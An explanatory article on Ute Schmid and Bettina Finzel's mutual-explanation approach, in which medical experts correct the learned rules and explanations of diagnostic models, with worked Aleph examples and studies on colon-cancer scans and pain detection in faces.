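# Ute Schmid's mutual explanations and the correction of learned models by experts

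## The proposal that experts should correct a model's reasons

Mutual explanation is an approach to machine learning in which a system explains its decision and a human expert can correct both the decision and the explanation, so that the learned model changes. Ute Schmid, professor of cognitive systems at the University of Bamberg in Germany, and Bettina Finzel, then a doctoral candidate in Schmid's group, proposed it for medical diagnosis in *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine* (2020). It is a form of human-in-the-loop learning, in which a person's feedback repeatedly changes the model. Unlike the usual forms, it lets a physician accept a diagnosis but reject the system's reasons for it.

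Schmid holds diplomas in psychology and computer science and has been a professor at Bamberg since 2004, according to TAO, an alliance of universities in Upper Franconia. Her training in psychology shows in her work. *The AI Scout* is a portrait of her published by bidt, the Bavarian digital research institute on whose board she sits. In it, she says that computer scientists have never learned to ask when an explanation helps, and she objects to systems in which people only approve an AI system's decisions without scrutiny. Finzel began working on the subject as a master's student, with a 2019 thesis on using explanations to generate constraints for a learning program.

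Both worked on TraMeExCo (Transparent Medical Expert Companion), which ran from September 2018 into 2021. The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded it with 1.3 million euros, about 290,000 of which went to Bamberg, according to the University of Bamberg's *Joint Diagnoses by Humans and AI*. Its two main applications were detecting colon cancer in microscope scans of tissue and detecting pain in videos of the faces of patients who cannot report it. Achter and Rosenbaum, in *Medical Companions Help Doctors Diagnose Pain and Cancer*, mention sedated patients in intensive care and people with dementia. Two Fraunhofer institutes worked on the neural networks and on heat maps of what the networks respond to, while the Bamberg group was responsible for putting reasons into words. The project's poster, by Wittenberg, Benz and colleagues, lists correction by clinicians among the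 questions still to be researched.

### Black boxes and doubtful labels

Deep neural networks are black-box models, which means that people cannot see how they get from input to output. A pathologist who gets the output "advanced tumour" from one cannot tell whether it was based on the tumour or on something else, such as a quirk in how the laboratory stained the slide. *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* (Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid, 2020) cites work by Hägele and colleagues, who used heat maps to uncover several hidden biases in networks that analyse tissue images.

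Medical data add to the difficulty. Looking back on the project in *Human-Centered Explanations*, Finzel (2024) described them as often noisy and sparse, rarely balanced between classes, and tied to reference diagnoses of limited reliability. Cancerous tissue can mix with tissue that would be considered healthy if there were no tumour nearby. The ground truth for pain is even less reliable, since the patients who most need the system cannot report what they feel. Medical knowledge also changes, which leaves models trained on old data out of date.

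Asking physicians for their rules and programming those in would not be enough, because much of what experts know is tacit. In the talk *Reconciling Knowledge-Based and Data-Driven AI for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Schmid (2021) noted that experts may be unable to formulate every rule that a diagnosis requires, but that they recognise errors and can correct them. Bruckert and colleagues cite a finding from the computer scientist Martin Možina that experts find it easier to say why a particular case belongs to a class than to describe the class as a whole. The proposal is therefore to show the expert one case together with a reason and ask what is wrong with the reason.

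(There is an awkward side to this. If the reference diagnoses are doubtful because experts were unsure of them, then experts of the same kind will now be supplying the corrections. Finzel concedes that a biased or uncertain correction may harm a model.)

### Rules an expert can read

An expert can edit reasons only if they come in an editable form. Schmid and Finzel therefore turned to inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces readable logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Schmid likes to illustrate it with a family. The background knowledge is a list of facts: Matilda is the mother of Bill, Bill is the father of Megan, and so on through the family tree. The positive examples include "Matilda is a grandparent of Megan". The negative ones include "Megan is a grandparent of Matilda" and "Jake is a grandparent of Jake". From this material an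 ILP program can learn:

> X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y.

Each condition after the "if" is a literal. The program receives background knowledge *B*, positive examples *E⁺* and negative examples *E⁻*, and searches for a set of rules *H* that is complete and consistent. *H* is complete if *H* and *B* together logically imply every example in *E⁺*, and consistent if they imply no example in *E⁻*.

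FOIL, an ILP program from 1990 that Schmid uses to explain the search, builds a rule by adding one literal, or condition, at a time. A rule with no conditions would make everybody the grandparent of everybody. Adding "X is a parent of Z" rules out Megan as Matilda's grandparent, because the facts list no children for Megan, but Jake, who has children, still counts as his own grandparent. Adding "Z is a parent of Y" rules that out too. Once a rule covers no negative examples, the program keeps it, sets aside the positive examples it covers, and starts a new rule for any that remain.

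The medical example has the same shape. Pathologists use the code pT3 for a colon tumour that has grown past the muscle of the bowel wall, and the illustrative rule reads:

> Scan A belongs to class pT3 if A contains a tissue B, B is a tumour, C is fat, and B touches C.

The background knowledge defines the relation "touches" as holding between two areas that share at least one boundary point and no interior point. A pathologist can therefore contribute knowledge before learning, through definitions like this one, as well as afterwards, through corrections.

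In *Inductive Programming as Approach to Comprehensible Machine Learning*, Schmid acknowledges that ILP is brittle and copes poorly with noise, and that logic is poorly suited to expressing the complicated boundaries between classes that neural networks learn easily. But ILP can learn from few examples, which matters where labelled scans are scarce, and it handles relations among several objects directly. TraMeExCo's plan was to combine the two kinds of learning to get the accuracy of neural networks and the legibility of ILP.

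### How the exchange runs

Schmid and Finzel built the idea into an application named LearnWithME. The exchange starts from an initial ILP model and then goes round:

1. The model classifies a new case, for instance a tissue scan as pT3.
2. The expert accepts the label or asks for an explanation.
3. The system translates the rule behind the label into a sentence: this scan is pT3 because it contains a tumour that touches fat.
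4. The expert accepts the explanation or corrects it. The correction can concern this one case or the rule for the whole class, and it takes the form of a constraint, a requirement that every new rule must satisfy.
5. The correction and any new label go back into learning, the model adapts, and the next case comes up.

Bruckert and colleagues define mutual explanation as a cooperative exchange in which people and machines inform each other step by step, so that they perform better together. They count as explaining both giving arguments that make the relations in a domain explicit and adapting an existing model to someone else's corrective explanation. A system that displays reasons but cannot adapt to corrections therefore meets only part of this definition.

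If experts can correct only labels, a faulty rule can go unnoticed. Suppose a model has learned that a scan is pT3 if it contains a tumour and fat, wherever the two lie. On every scan where the tumour touches fat, the label is right, and the pathologist has nothing to correct. The fault shows only on a scan where tumour and fat are well apart. Correcting that label shows that the rule was wrong, but many other rules would fit the new label, and only some of them mention touching. A pathologist who sees the model's reason can object at the first scan that fat elsewhere in the picture is no ground for the diagnosis. Schmid calls such a model right for the wrong reason, a phrase she borrows from the computer scientists Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting.

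### What earlier systems let people do

Most parts of the proposal already existed. MYCIN, a medical expert system with handwritten rules, could show users the reasoning steps behind a conclusion. But MYCIN did not learn, so users had no learned model to correct.

Crayons (Bruckert and colleagues write "Crayon"), which Fails and Olsen (2003) presented in *Interactive Machine Learning*, was built for people who wanted an image classifier but knew nothing about image processing. The user painted a few pixels to mark a class, looked at the result, painted over the mistakes and retrained the classifier. This was a quick and concrete way to correct the labels of individual pixels.

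EluciDebug, a prototype for sorting email, came much closer. It listed the words that had counted towards a message's folder, and the user could raise or lower a word's weight. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) already described this as a two-way process in which the user explains corrections back to the system. In their test, participants' understanding of the learning system rose by 52%, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as participants using a conventional learning system. In argument-based machine learning, which Možina, Jure Žabkar and Ivan Bratko set out in 2007, the expert attaches an argument to a single example, and the learner has to find rules consistent with that argument.

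Both two-way explanation and learning from an expert's reasons existed before 2020. Schmid and Finzel made a narrower contribution, more useful for pathology, by extending two-way explanation to rules about relations. Such a rule can state that fat has to be next to the tumour, while a word weight can record only that "fat" matters.

### Why highlighted pixels are not enough

When TraMeExCo began, explaining an image classifier usually meant colouring the image. Two methods recur in the Bamberg work. LIME hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the classifier's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output through the network and gives each pixel a score for its contribution. Both methods give the physician an image with some regions highlighted.

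When a tumour touches fat, a heat map can highlight both tissues. The pathologist can then see that both regions counted, but not whether their contact counted or only their joint presence. Even if the colour gathered along the border between them, where a trained eye would notice it, the pathologist would be supplying the word "touches" and couldn't know whether the model contains anything that corresponds to it.

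Absence is even harder to highlight. Finzel points out that an image has the same number of pixels whether or not an object is in it, so there is no spot to colour for a missing object. Some heat maps use a second colour for evidence against a class, but the viewer still has to work out which property the colour refers to. Highlighting also doesn't show the value of a feature. In Schmid's example, a bright patch over the eyes does not show whether they are open or shut, which a nurse would want to know when looking at a patient who may be in pain. A sentence can easily express all of these things.

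A sentence is also easier to correct than a coloured patch on an image, which matters more for this proposal than being easier to read. The sentence lists conditions, and an expert can delete one or object that one is missing. An expert can only recolour a patch. CAIPI, a method that turns a user's correction of an explanation into new training examples, works this way on images.

Schmid wants to keep pictures, and the Bamberg group has consistently argued for using them alongside words. A reader can take in at a glance from a highlight what a sentence spells out word by word. Finzel later gives pictures rather more credit than the early papers did. In her account, experts mostly check whether a model's output fits structures they already know, and a highlight or a short summary may be enough for that, while novices, and experts with an unclear case, need the detail. This weakens the claim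 that experts need words for routine checking. The argument for using words in correction still holds, because recognising a familiar pattern in a heat map gives the expert no way to amend the rule behind it.

Another worry is that the verbal explanation may not describe the model that classified the scans. When an ILP model makes the classification, the explanation is faithful because it states the rule the model used. But Bruckert and colleagues also allow for a neural network to classify the scans first and for ILP to learn rules from the network's labels. The explanation then describes the ILP model rather than the network, and the two may reach their results differently even if they have agreed on every scan so far. Correcting the rules adapts the ILP model but doesn't guarantee any change in the network.

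### From a loop to a companion

In September 2020 Schmid and Finzel, now working with their Bamberg colleague Sebastian Bruckert, made the loop part of a larger plan for an "expert companion", a system that supports physicians in their daily work, adapts to them, and leaves the decision to them. They presented the plan as a roadmap for developers, with mutual explanation at its centre.

They distinguish two needs that are often grouped together as "explainable AI". Domain experts and developers want to know how a model works in general, while people affected by a single decision want to know the reasons for it. Experts can likewise correct either a class rule or the explanation of a single case. The companion should also report how uncertain it is, and distinguish uncertainty caused by noisy or mislabelled data from uncertainty caused by the model. They also list liability, because someone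 has to answer for the harm if a physician follows a bad recommendation.

The roadmap also covers patient records, for which Bruckert and colleagues suggest combining LIME with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. LIME normally tests a text classifier by deleting words at random, which yields texts that no physician would write. Varying whole topics would keep the test texts realistic and produce explanations in terms of topics. A physician could also compose a document with chosen content and see how the classifier labels it, a procedure they call semantic interrogation. They justify these methods by the need for "semantic alignment", which means that physician and system must use the same concepts before either can usefully correct the other.

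Schmid had hoped that people would perform "better" with a companion system than alone, which she said might mean more efficiently, more correctly, or with a greater feeling of security. A physician can feel more secure without being right more often. Bruckert and colleagues expected explanation and participation to increase trust, but their roadmap is a design and includes no trial with physicians. Its colon-cancer rules belong to what they call a hypothetical diagnostic domain, and the microscope images the University of Bamberg used to illustrate the prototype show only healthy tissue.

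## How a correction changes a learned rule

When a pathologist objects to one of LearnWithME's reasons, the system turns the objection into a constraint and passes it to Aleph, the ILP program that Schmid and Finzel extended. Aleph then learns the rules again, so nobody edits them by hand. The correction's effect on the model therefore depends on how Aleph searches.

### What Aleph searches for

As in the grandparent example, Aleph has to find rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. *Explanation as a process* (Finzel, Tafler and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that the examples must contain no errors. If a label is wrong, a rule that fits all the labels will probably be wrong too.

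Aleph is short for "A Learning Engine for Proposing Hypotheses". Its technique goes by the name of mode-directed inverse entailment, as Finzel (2019), in *Learning Expressive First Order Rules*, told students in Prague. It works roughly like this:

1. Aleph picks one positive example, say a scan labelled pT3.
2. It gathers everything that the background knowledge implies about this scan into one very long rule. A programmer has specified beforehand, in "mode declarations", which relations may appear in it.
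3. It tries out shorter rules built from the conditions in the long one, starting with the shortest. By default, a rule's score is the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones. Aleph keeps the best rule that covers no negative example.
4. Like FOIL, it then repeats the search for any positive examples that are left.

The long rule keeps the search manageable, because Aleph only has to consider conditions that are true of the scan it started from.

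### Six imaginary scans

The scans below are made up for illustration. For each scan, the background knowledge records only whether it contains a tumour, whether the tumour is large, and whether the tumour touches fat.

| Scan | Correct class | Tumour | Large | Touches fat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pT3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | pT3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | pT3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | not pT3 | yes | yes | no |
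| 5 | not pT3 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | not pT3 | no | – | – |

If Aleph sees all six with the correct labels and starts from scan 1, it compares these candidates:

| A scan is pT3 if it contains … | Covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a tumour | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| a large tumour | 1, 2, 4 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| a tumour that touches fat | 1, 2, 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| a large tumour that touches fat | 1, 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

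Aleph chooses the rule about contact with fat, and the expert has nothing to correct. Real training data are less likely to lead to the right rule. Suppose that Aleph is trained only on scans 1, 2, 3 and 6. "Contains a tumour" is then the shortest rule that fits every label, so Aleph keeps it. The rule is too general and produces false alarms on scans 4 and 5 when they are added. Adding the condition that the tumour touches fat removes both errors.

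Rules can also be too specific. Suppose Aleph has all six scans, but somebody has mislabelled scan 3 as "not pT3". The only rule that fits all the labels is now "contains a large tumour that touches fat", which will miss every small pT3 tumour. A pathologist would spot the fault quickly, because pT3 depends on how deep the tumour has grown, not on its size.

### From a marked phrase to a constraint

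Each phrase in LearnWithME's verbal explanation comes from a literal in the rule. When the expert marks a phrase, the system can trace it back to that literal and forbid it in future rules, or require a literal that the explanation lacks. For the imaginary scans, the two kinds of constraint look like this in Aleph's language, Prolog:

```prolog
% Require: reject any pT3 rule that does not mention contact with fat
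false :- hypothesis(pt3(_), Body, _),
         \+ occurs_in(touches_fat(_), Body).

% Forbid: reject any pT3 rule that mentions a large tumour
false :- hypothesis(pt3(_), Body, _),
         occurs_in(large(_), Body).
```

Aleph rejects any candidate rule from which `false` follows. `hypothesis` fetches the candidate that Aleph is evaluating, `Body` holds its conditions, `\+` means "not", and `occurs_in` stands for a small helper program that checks whether a literal is among the conditions.

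Once a rule contains a forbidden literal, every longer version contains it too, so Aleph could safely abandon that whole branch of the search. But a rule that lacks a required literal may still gain it, so Aleph has to reject the rule as it stands but keep extending it.

The first constraint excludes the rule "contains a tumour", which is too general. Aleph then learns "contains a tumour that touches fat" from the same scans.

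The second constraint, which forbids the use of size, may not be enough to correct the too-specific rule. The best remaining candidate is "a tumour that touches fat", but this covers scan 3, which is still labelled as a negative example. If Aleph may tolerate no exceptions, it finds no general rule. This is inconvenient, but it helps the pathologist find the wrong label on scan 3. Once the pathologist corrects that label too, Aleph learns the right rule.

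### Why deleting a condition can shrink a model

In Schmid and Finzel's interface example, the expert deletes a condition from an explanation, and the corrected model then covers *fewer* cases than before. This looks logically impossible, because a rule with one condition fewer is easier to satisfy and so must cover at least as many cases as it did.

This can happen with the six scans if scan 3 now has the right label but somebody has mislabelled scan 4 as pT3. Aleph starts from scan 4 and learns the rule "contains a large tumour", which covers scans 1, 2 and 4. It can't use "contains a tumour" because that also covers scan 5. It then adds a second rule, about touching fat, to cover scan 3. Together the rules cover scans 1 to 4.

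The pathologist now marks "large" as irrelevant. Aleph searches again from the beginning under this constraint instead of just deleting the word from the old rule. Deleting it would leave "contains a tumour", which covers five scans. Without size, Aleph can't tell scan 4 from scan 5, so no acceptable rule covers scan 4. Only the rule about fat remains, and it covers three scans. Scan 4, which drops out, is the mislabelled scan that the old model had wrongly classified as pT3.

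An expert's correction narrows the set of models Aleph can choose from. It doesn't directly edit the rule's text, even if the interface makes it look that way. The new model can therefore differ from the old one in parts the expert never touched, so it would be sensible for the interface to show which cases are now classified differently.

### The test on artificial data

Schmid and Finzel tested the method in 2020 on a small artificial data set about colon cancer that included deliberately wrong labels. Correcting explanations led to fewer false positives. It also seemed to reduce the number of corrections the user needed to make, but the method took more computation.

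This is about what one would expect from the scan 4 example. It is evidence that the mechanism works, but weak evidence for anything beyond that. With artificial data, the researchers know which labels are wrong and what the right rule looks like, so they can supply a good correction. Pathologists often know neither for certain. The data set was also small, and the method repeats its search after every correction, which could take much longer with more data.

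Finzel concluded from the project in 2024 that corrective feedback improves models in certain cases, "although probably limited in number". She found it most helpful when a single constraint can filter out all the noise in a data set at once. For example, if one laboratory had labelled all its large tumours pT3, a constraint forbidding size as a condition would filter out the whole batch. Such a constraint wouldn't work for random labelling errors, because they share no condition to forbid. Finzel also considers constraints useful when they don't improve the model, because they let an expert explore how it behaves and examine the quality of the data.

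Finzel also warns that a correction can contradict parts of a model that are needed for other classes or subclasses. For example, a model might have a separate rule for scans in which a tumour has passed the muscle but the section shows no fat at that spot. The constraint that every pT3 rule must mention fat would remove that rule. She suggests, among other things, adding "soft" constraints to the hard ones. In *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks* (2025), she describes a simple check that compares the constrained model's performance with that of its unconstrained predecessor.

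Fuller accounts of the method are hard to find. Finzel's staff page at the University of Bamberg, *Bettina Finzel*, lists her master's thesis on constraints as unpublished. In 2020, Schmid and Finzel promised a larger evaluation, but they appear never to have published it. No title on the staff page mentions one, and Finzel's 2024 review still relies on the 2020 paper to argue for correcting rules. Two bachelor's students continued the work in their theses. Michael Fuchs wrote about making interactive learning with Aleph faster (2020), and Antonia Höfer wrote about adding global constraints to LearnWithME (2021).

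### Finding the faulty step

A pathologist may see that an explanation is wrong without knowing which part is wrong. The rule may be correct but rely on a false fact, for instance if an image classifier has mistaken some other tissue for fat. Constraining the rule would then be the wrong correction.

*Explanation as a process* describes a way for users to examine the reasoning behind a classification. Finzel and colleagues used a toy world of animals and plants in which Aleph had to learn who "tracks down" whom from eight positive and eight negative examples. It learned two rules, that carnivores track down herbivores and that herbivores track down plants. To classify a case, the system constructs a logical proof and stores its steps as a tree, which the user can explore by asking questions.

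Explanations have three levels. A global explanation gives the rules for the whole class. A local explanation applies one rule to one case. For example, Bobby tracks down the dandelion because Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant. With a drill-down question, the user can then ask for the reason behind one of these conditions, such as why Bobby is a herbivore, and the answer is that Bobby is a rabbit. The user can keep asking until the answer is a bare fact, and then the system can show a picture.

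The user can trace a wrong conclusion to the rule or fact that produced it, which is useful for correction. But the 2021 system only answers questions. Finzel and colleagues left correction to future work and pointed to LearnWithME as the system that supported it. They also had not yet tested the dialogue with users.

Another aid is the near miss, an example that is very similar to members of a class but doesn't belong to it. The computer scientist Patrick Winston used near misses in 1970 to teach a program what an arch is. Two pillars with a block on top make an arch, but not if the pillars touch. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021) reversed the roles in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, where the program produces the near miss and the human learns from it.

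Their algorithm, GENME, starts from a local explanation, such as "Ian is Kate's grandfather because Ian is male, Ian is a parent of Tom, and Tom is a parent of Kate." It swaps a condition for its opposite, here "male" for "female", and looks for people who satisfy the altered rule. It finds Jodie, who is not Kate's grandfather because she is female. Swapping "parent" for "child" in both places yields Mat, who is Ian's grandson. GENME ranks these near misses by how many people in the explanation have changed. Jodie replaces only Ian, so she has degree 1, and Mat's case changes two of the three people, so it has degree 2.

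GENME selects near misses from the existing data rather than inventing them. This is appealing in medicine, where an invented scan might show something that could not occur in a real body. The user has to specify beforehand which conditions count as opposites.

Rabold and colleagues also studied which kinds of explanation people prefer, but they did not test whether near misses help people correct a model. There is reason to think they would. With the too-specific rule about large tumours, the system could offer scan 3 as a near miss to scan 1 and explain that scan 3 isn't pT3 because its tumour is not large. A pathologist who had missed the word "large" in the original explanation would have trouble overlooking it here.

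### What an expert has no words for

Every correction so far has used conditions already in the background knowledge, and this restriction is the method's main limit. A pathologist may believe that the ragged edge of a tumour matters more than its contact with fat. If the background knowledge has no literal for ragged edges, the pathologist cannot require or forbid them in a rule. Somebody first has to define "ragged", add it to the mode declarations, and determine for every scan whether it applies, which takes programming and possibly training another image classifier.

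Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) report a real objection of this kind in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*. To explain why an X-ray did not show Covid, a program listed five conditions, including a low probability of air-space opacification (clouding of the lung). A senior radiologist replied that the explanation failed to mention such clouding in the right upper lobe. None of the five conditions specified where in the lung a finding lies. In a system like LearnWithME, the radiologist could insist on clouding in that lobe only if the vocabulary had a term for its location.

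The vocabulary can also be too coarse. If it contains "touches" but the constraint doesn't specify what touches what, a rule about a tumour touching muscle will satisfy the constraint.

### A protocol for two-way exchange

Ashwin Srinivasan, who wrote Aleph, and his co-authors Bain and Coiera argued in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) that people and learning systems should be intelligible to each other. They proposed two tests. A machine's explanation was intelligible to a person if that person refutes it, and a person's knowledge was intelligible to the machine if the machine performs better after using it. Failing a test doesn't show a lack of intelligibility, since the machine may already have the knowledge that the expert gives it.

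Baskar and colleagues developed this into a protocol called PXP (Predict and Explain). Two parties take turns sending each other a prediction, an explanation and a tag. The tag depends on how the sender's own view compares with what the other party last sent:

| Prediction and explanation | Tag |
|---|---|
| agrees with both | RATIFY |
| disagrees with one, and changes its own model | REVISE |
| disagrees with one, and does not change | REFUTE |
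| disagrees with both | REJECT |

A pathologist who accepts the label pT3 but not the reason for it would send REFUTE, and a system that then learned a new rule would reply with REVISE. The protocol thus keeps a running record of whether each side takes the other's explanations into account, which Schmid and Finzel's loop lacked. It does not specify how the machine revises its model, but Aleph's constraints provide a way to do that.

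The 2023 paper contains definitions, proofs and case studies from the literature, but no working program. *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) presents one for the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) includes PXP in its survey of the protocols AI agents use to communicate.

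Mestha and colleagues had the model diagnose 20 chest X-rays and plan the synthesis of 20 drug molecules, with at most ten messages per case. They counted an exchange as two-way intelligible if each side ratified or revised at least once and neither sent REJECT. Of the 20 exchanges in each task, 19 on X-rays (the median of five runs) and 18 on drugs met this standard. In separate sessions with two chemists, the figures were 19 and 17. The language model revised its answer at least once, without refuting or rejecting anything, in 15 of the X-ray exchanges.

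These numbers should be treated with some caution. No radiologist took part, so a database of finished reports stood in for one, and a language model judged whether two explanations agreed. Because the reports were fixed, the X-ray exchanges could show correction in only one direction. The measure is also lenient, since a language model that gave in to every objection, right or wrong, would score very well on it.

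Language models loosen the limit on vocabulary, since a radiologist can write "right upper lobe" and the model will interpret it in some way. But in this version of PXP, an objection is added only to the text that the model reads for that case, and each new case starts with an empty context. In Schmid and Finzel's system, a constraint applies to every pT3 rule that Aleph learns afterwards.

A revised answer may not be a better one. With the database, the program let the language model revise only if this raised its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and the model's performance improved as the exchanges grew longer. The sessions with the two chemists had no such check, and Mestha and colleagues point out that the model could treat a chemist's reply as intelligible and revise accordingly without performing any better.

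## Studies on faces in pain and other medical images

TraMeExCo's second application was detecting pain in faces. The researchers had real data for this, because psychologists at Bamberg had already filmed people in pain and coded their facial movements by hand.

### Why carers read pain from faces

Many people with dementia gradually lose the ability to say whether something hurts. In *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia*, Kunz, Seuss and colleagues (2017) write that a patient's own report of pain may not be valid if they score below 18 on the Mini Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking. They cite an estimate that up to 80% of people with dementia in care homes regularly experience pain.

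The face is one of the best remaining signs of pain in people with dementia, because they make the same kinds of facial movements in pain as other people. But nurses see a patient for a few seconds or minutes at a time, often while washing or moving them, and the most frequent sign, a tightening around the eyes, is brief and easy to miss. Professional carers also consistently underestimate pain. Kunz and colleagues cite a study in which carers recognised it no better than people with no experience of caring for such patients.

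Researchers describe these movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each visible movement of the facial muscles, or action unit, a number. Action unit 4 is a lowering of the brows, 7 a tightening of the eyelids and 9 a wrinkling of the nose. No single action unit indicates pain, but Bamberg psychologists found three stable patterns, all with narrowed eyes. One adds furrowed brows and a wrinkled nose, another only furrowed brows, and the third an open mouth.

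Disgust, like pain, wrinkles the nose and raises the upper lip, so a detector trained only on painful and neutral faces may mistake it for pain. A patient could then be given unnecessary painkillers and become drowsy. Kunz and colleagues therefore wanted the training videos to include other kinds of distress. They also wanted spontaneous expressions, since acted ones involve different muscles and timing. Because it would be unethical to distress people with dementia for this purpose, they planned to train the detector on healthy volunteers first and then test it on patients.

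### A grammar of pain

Most systems use only information about which action units occur. Schmid's group wanted to know whether the order of the units also helps to identify pain, so they treated each episode as a sentence and its action units as words. Their method, alignment-based learning, compares sentences to find parts that can replace each other. For example, two episodes might both begin with lowered brows and end with a raised lip, but in between, the eyelids tighten in one and close in the other. The method infers that tightening and closing are interchangeable in this position, and builds grammar rules from many such comparisons.

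Schmid, Siebers and colleagues (2012), in *Applying Grammar Inference To Identify Generalized Patterns of Facial Expressions of Pain*, found that the learned grammars covered a reasonably high share of pain sequences not used for learning. But they could not remove many rules without losing this ability. Siebers, Schmid and Seuß (2016), in *Characterizing facial expressions by grammars of action unit sequences*, studied the problem again using 347 pain episodes from 86 people. They added a procedure for dropping rules that contributed little, and also tried using only the relevant action units. They called the resulting grammar a first approximation to a "grammar of pain".

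All the episodes showed pain, which limits what the grammar can do. A grammar that accepted every possible sequence would cover all unseen pain episodes but could not tell pain from disgust. The rules are readable, though, so an expert could in principle object to one of them.

### What a neural network looked at

Weitz, Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Deep-learned faces of pain and emotions*, instead used VGG-Face, a neural network already trained to recognise faces. They trained it further on about 24,000 video frames each of pain, disgust and happiness. The frames came from the BioVid database, for which researchers caused pain by heating volunteers' arms. The disgust and happiness frames came from a part of the database described as posed, so the network may partly have learned to tell acted expressions from real ones.

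They split the data into five parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other four. Its accuracy on the best part was 67%, where guessing would give about 33%. It classified 28% of the happy frames as pain.

Weitz and colleagues then applied layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME to a few images. The heat maps highlighted similar areas for pain and happiness, namely the eyes, nose and mouth. LIME also picked out patches outside the face. The network correctly recognised pain in one image from a different database, of people with shoulder pain, but a patch of hair counted towards that classification and parts of the face counted against it.

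Any nurse could have objected that hair is not a sign of pain, but the study had no way to feed that objection back into the network. Weitz and colleagues suggested adding verbal explanations instead, for example that a face in pain must have tightened eyelids.

### Pain research stopped at explanation

On the poster *Make Pain Estimation Transparent*, Rieger, Finzel and colleagues (2019) adapted TraMeExCo's plan of combining networks with ILP to pain. They proposed a Bayesian neural network to detect the action units. Such a network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number, so it can also indicate how uncertain its output is. Aleph would then learn rules about pain from the action units. The poster contains no results, only a few example rules, each covering two positive examples. One distinguishes pain from both fear and disgust:

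> A face shows pain if it contains lowered brows and a wrinkled nose.

A pain researcher could correct this rule. Only one of the three patterns that Kunz and colleagues describe includes a wrinkled nose, so the rule would miss people who show pain in either of the other two ways.

Two later studies improved the explanations. In one, *Deriving Temporal Prototypes from Saliency Map Clusters* (2021), Finzel, Kollmann and colleagues condensed the heat maps from a video into a few typical ones, so that a researcher doesn't have to inspect every frame. Their evaluation found that these "temporal prototypes" summarised changes over time well. The prototypes show how a network detects action units, a step before deciding whether the person is in pain.

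Schmid suggested in 2018 that observers who confuse pain with disgust might benefit from seeing the two contrasted. In *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses*, Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) developed such contrasts for video sequences. They used near misses, as GENME had done for family trees, showing a pain sequence beside a very similar one of disgust.

The pain research appears to have gone only as far as explaining pain models, since none of these studies reports a nurse or physician correcting one through the mutual-explanation loop.

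Correction would be especially delicate here because nurses underestimate pain, and they could teach the model to do the same if they corrected its labels. Correcting its reasons may be safer, because someone who can't tell whether a patient is in pain can still tell that hair has nothing to do with pain.

### Right for the wrong reason

The network's use of hair is the kind of fault for which Teso and Kersting designed CAIPI in 2019. (The name isn't an acronym. CAIPI relies on LIME, and caipirinhas are made of limes.) It needs a few labelled images and a larger pool of unlabelled ones:

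1. CAIPI trains a model on the labelled images.
2. It selects the unlabelled image about which the model is least certain.
3. It shows the user the model's label for this image and LIME's explanation, the patches that counted most.
4. The user judges both. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the part of the image that should have counted.
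5. In the latter case, CAIPI creates counterexamples. These are new training images with the same label that keep the right reason and change or remove the wrong one.
6. It adds the image and any counterexamples to the labelled set, retrains the model, and selects the next image.

For the shoulder-pain image, the user would mark the face. CAIPI could then produce several copies with the same face and different hair, all labelled "pain", so that hair would predict the label poorly. Schmid and Finzel's 2020 test left out this case, in which the model gives the right label for the wrong reason.

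Emanuel Slany, a doctoral student of Schmid's, describes the original test in the thesis *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2025). Teso and Kersting added coloured pixels to small pictures of clothes, and the colour indicated the type of garment. As counterexamples, they used copies with the pixels in random colours. With five copies per correction, the model did better on test images where the pixels no longer indicated the answer. This shows that the method can remove a false clue, at least when the researchers planted the clue and know exactly how to vary it.

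### CAIPI on medical scans

In *CAIPI in Practice* (2022), Slany, Ott and colleagues, including Schmid, tried the method on CT scans. They trained a small neural network to distinguish chest scans from abdominal scans and, in a separate experiment, pullovers from T-shirts. They started with 100 labelled images and added one more in each of 100 rounds. To make a counterexample, the program cut out the region the user had marked, then resized, rotated and moved it.

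They also extended CAIPI so that users corrected the explanation when the label was wrong, as well as when it was right for the wrong reason. The table gives the highest accuracy, in per cent, that the network reached in any round:

| Task and cases with corrected explanations | No counterexamples | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, right label only | 96.02 | 95.42 | 94.51 | 96.75 |
| Scans, right or wrong label | 96.83 | 97.48 | 96.92 | 97.52 |
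| Clothes, right label only | 95.64 | 94.79 | 95.40 | 94.95 |
| Clothes, right or wrong label | 94.33 | 95.02 | 94.24 | 94.10 |

Correcting explanations made no clear difference to accuracy. Without counterexamples, the original and extended versions do the same thing, yet their scores differ by 0.8 points on scans and 1.3 on clothes, which gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance. Adding one counterexample in the extended version raised accuracy by only about 0.7 points on either task.

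The explanations did not improve either. Slany and colleagues measured how much the region LIME highlighted overlapped with the region they had marked as correct. The overlap stayed at roughly 40 to 45% for scans and 63 to 66% for clothes, however many counterexamples they used.

The more encouraging result is that CAIPI needed only 200 images to match the 94.67% that the same network reached on scans after ordinary training with 14,000. It did so with or without counterexamples, so the reduction did not come from correcting explanations. It may have come from choosing informative images, or the task may have been easy. A comparison with 200 randomly chosen images would have helped to settle this.

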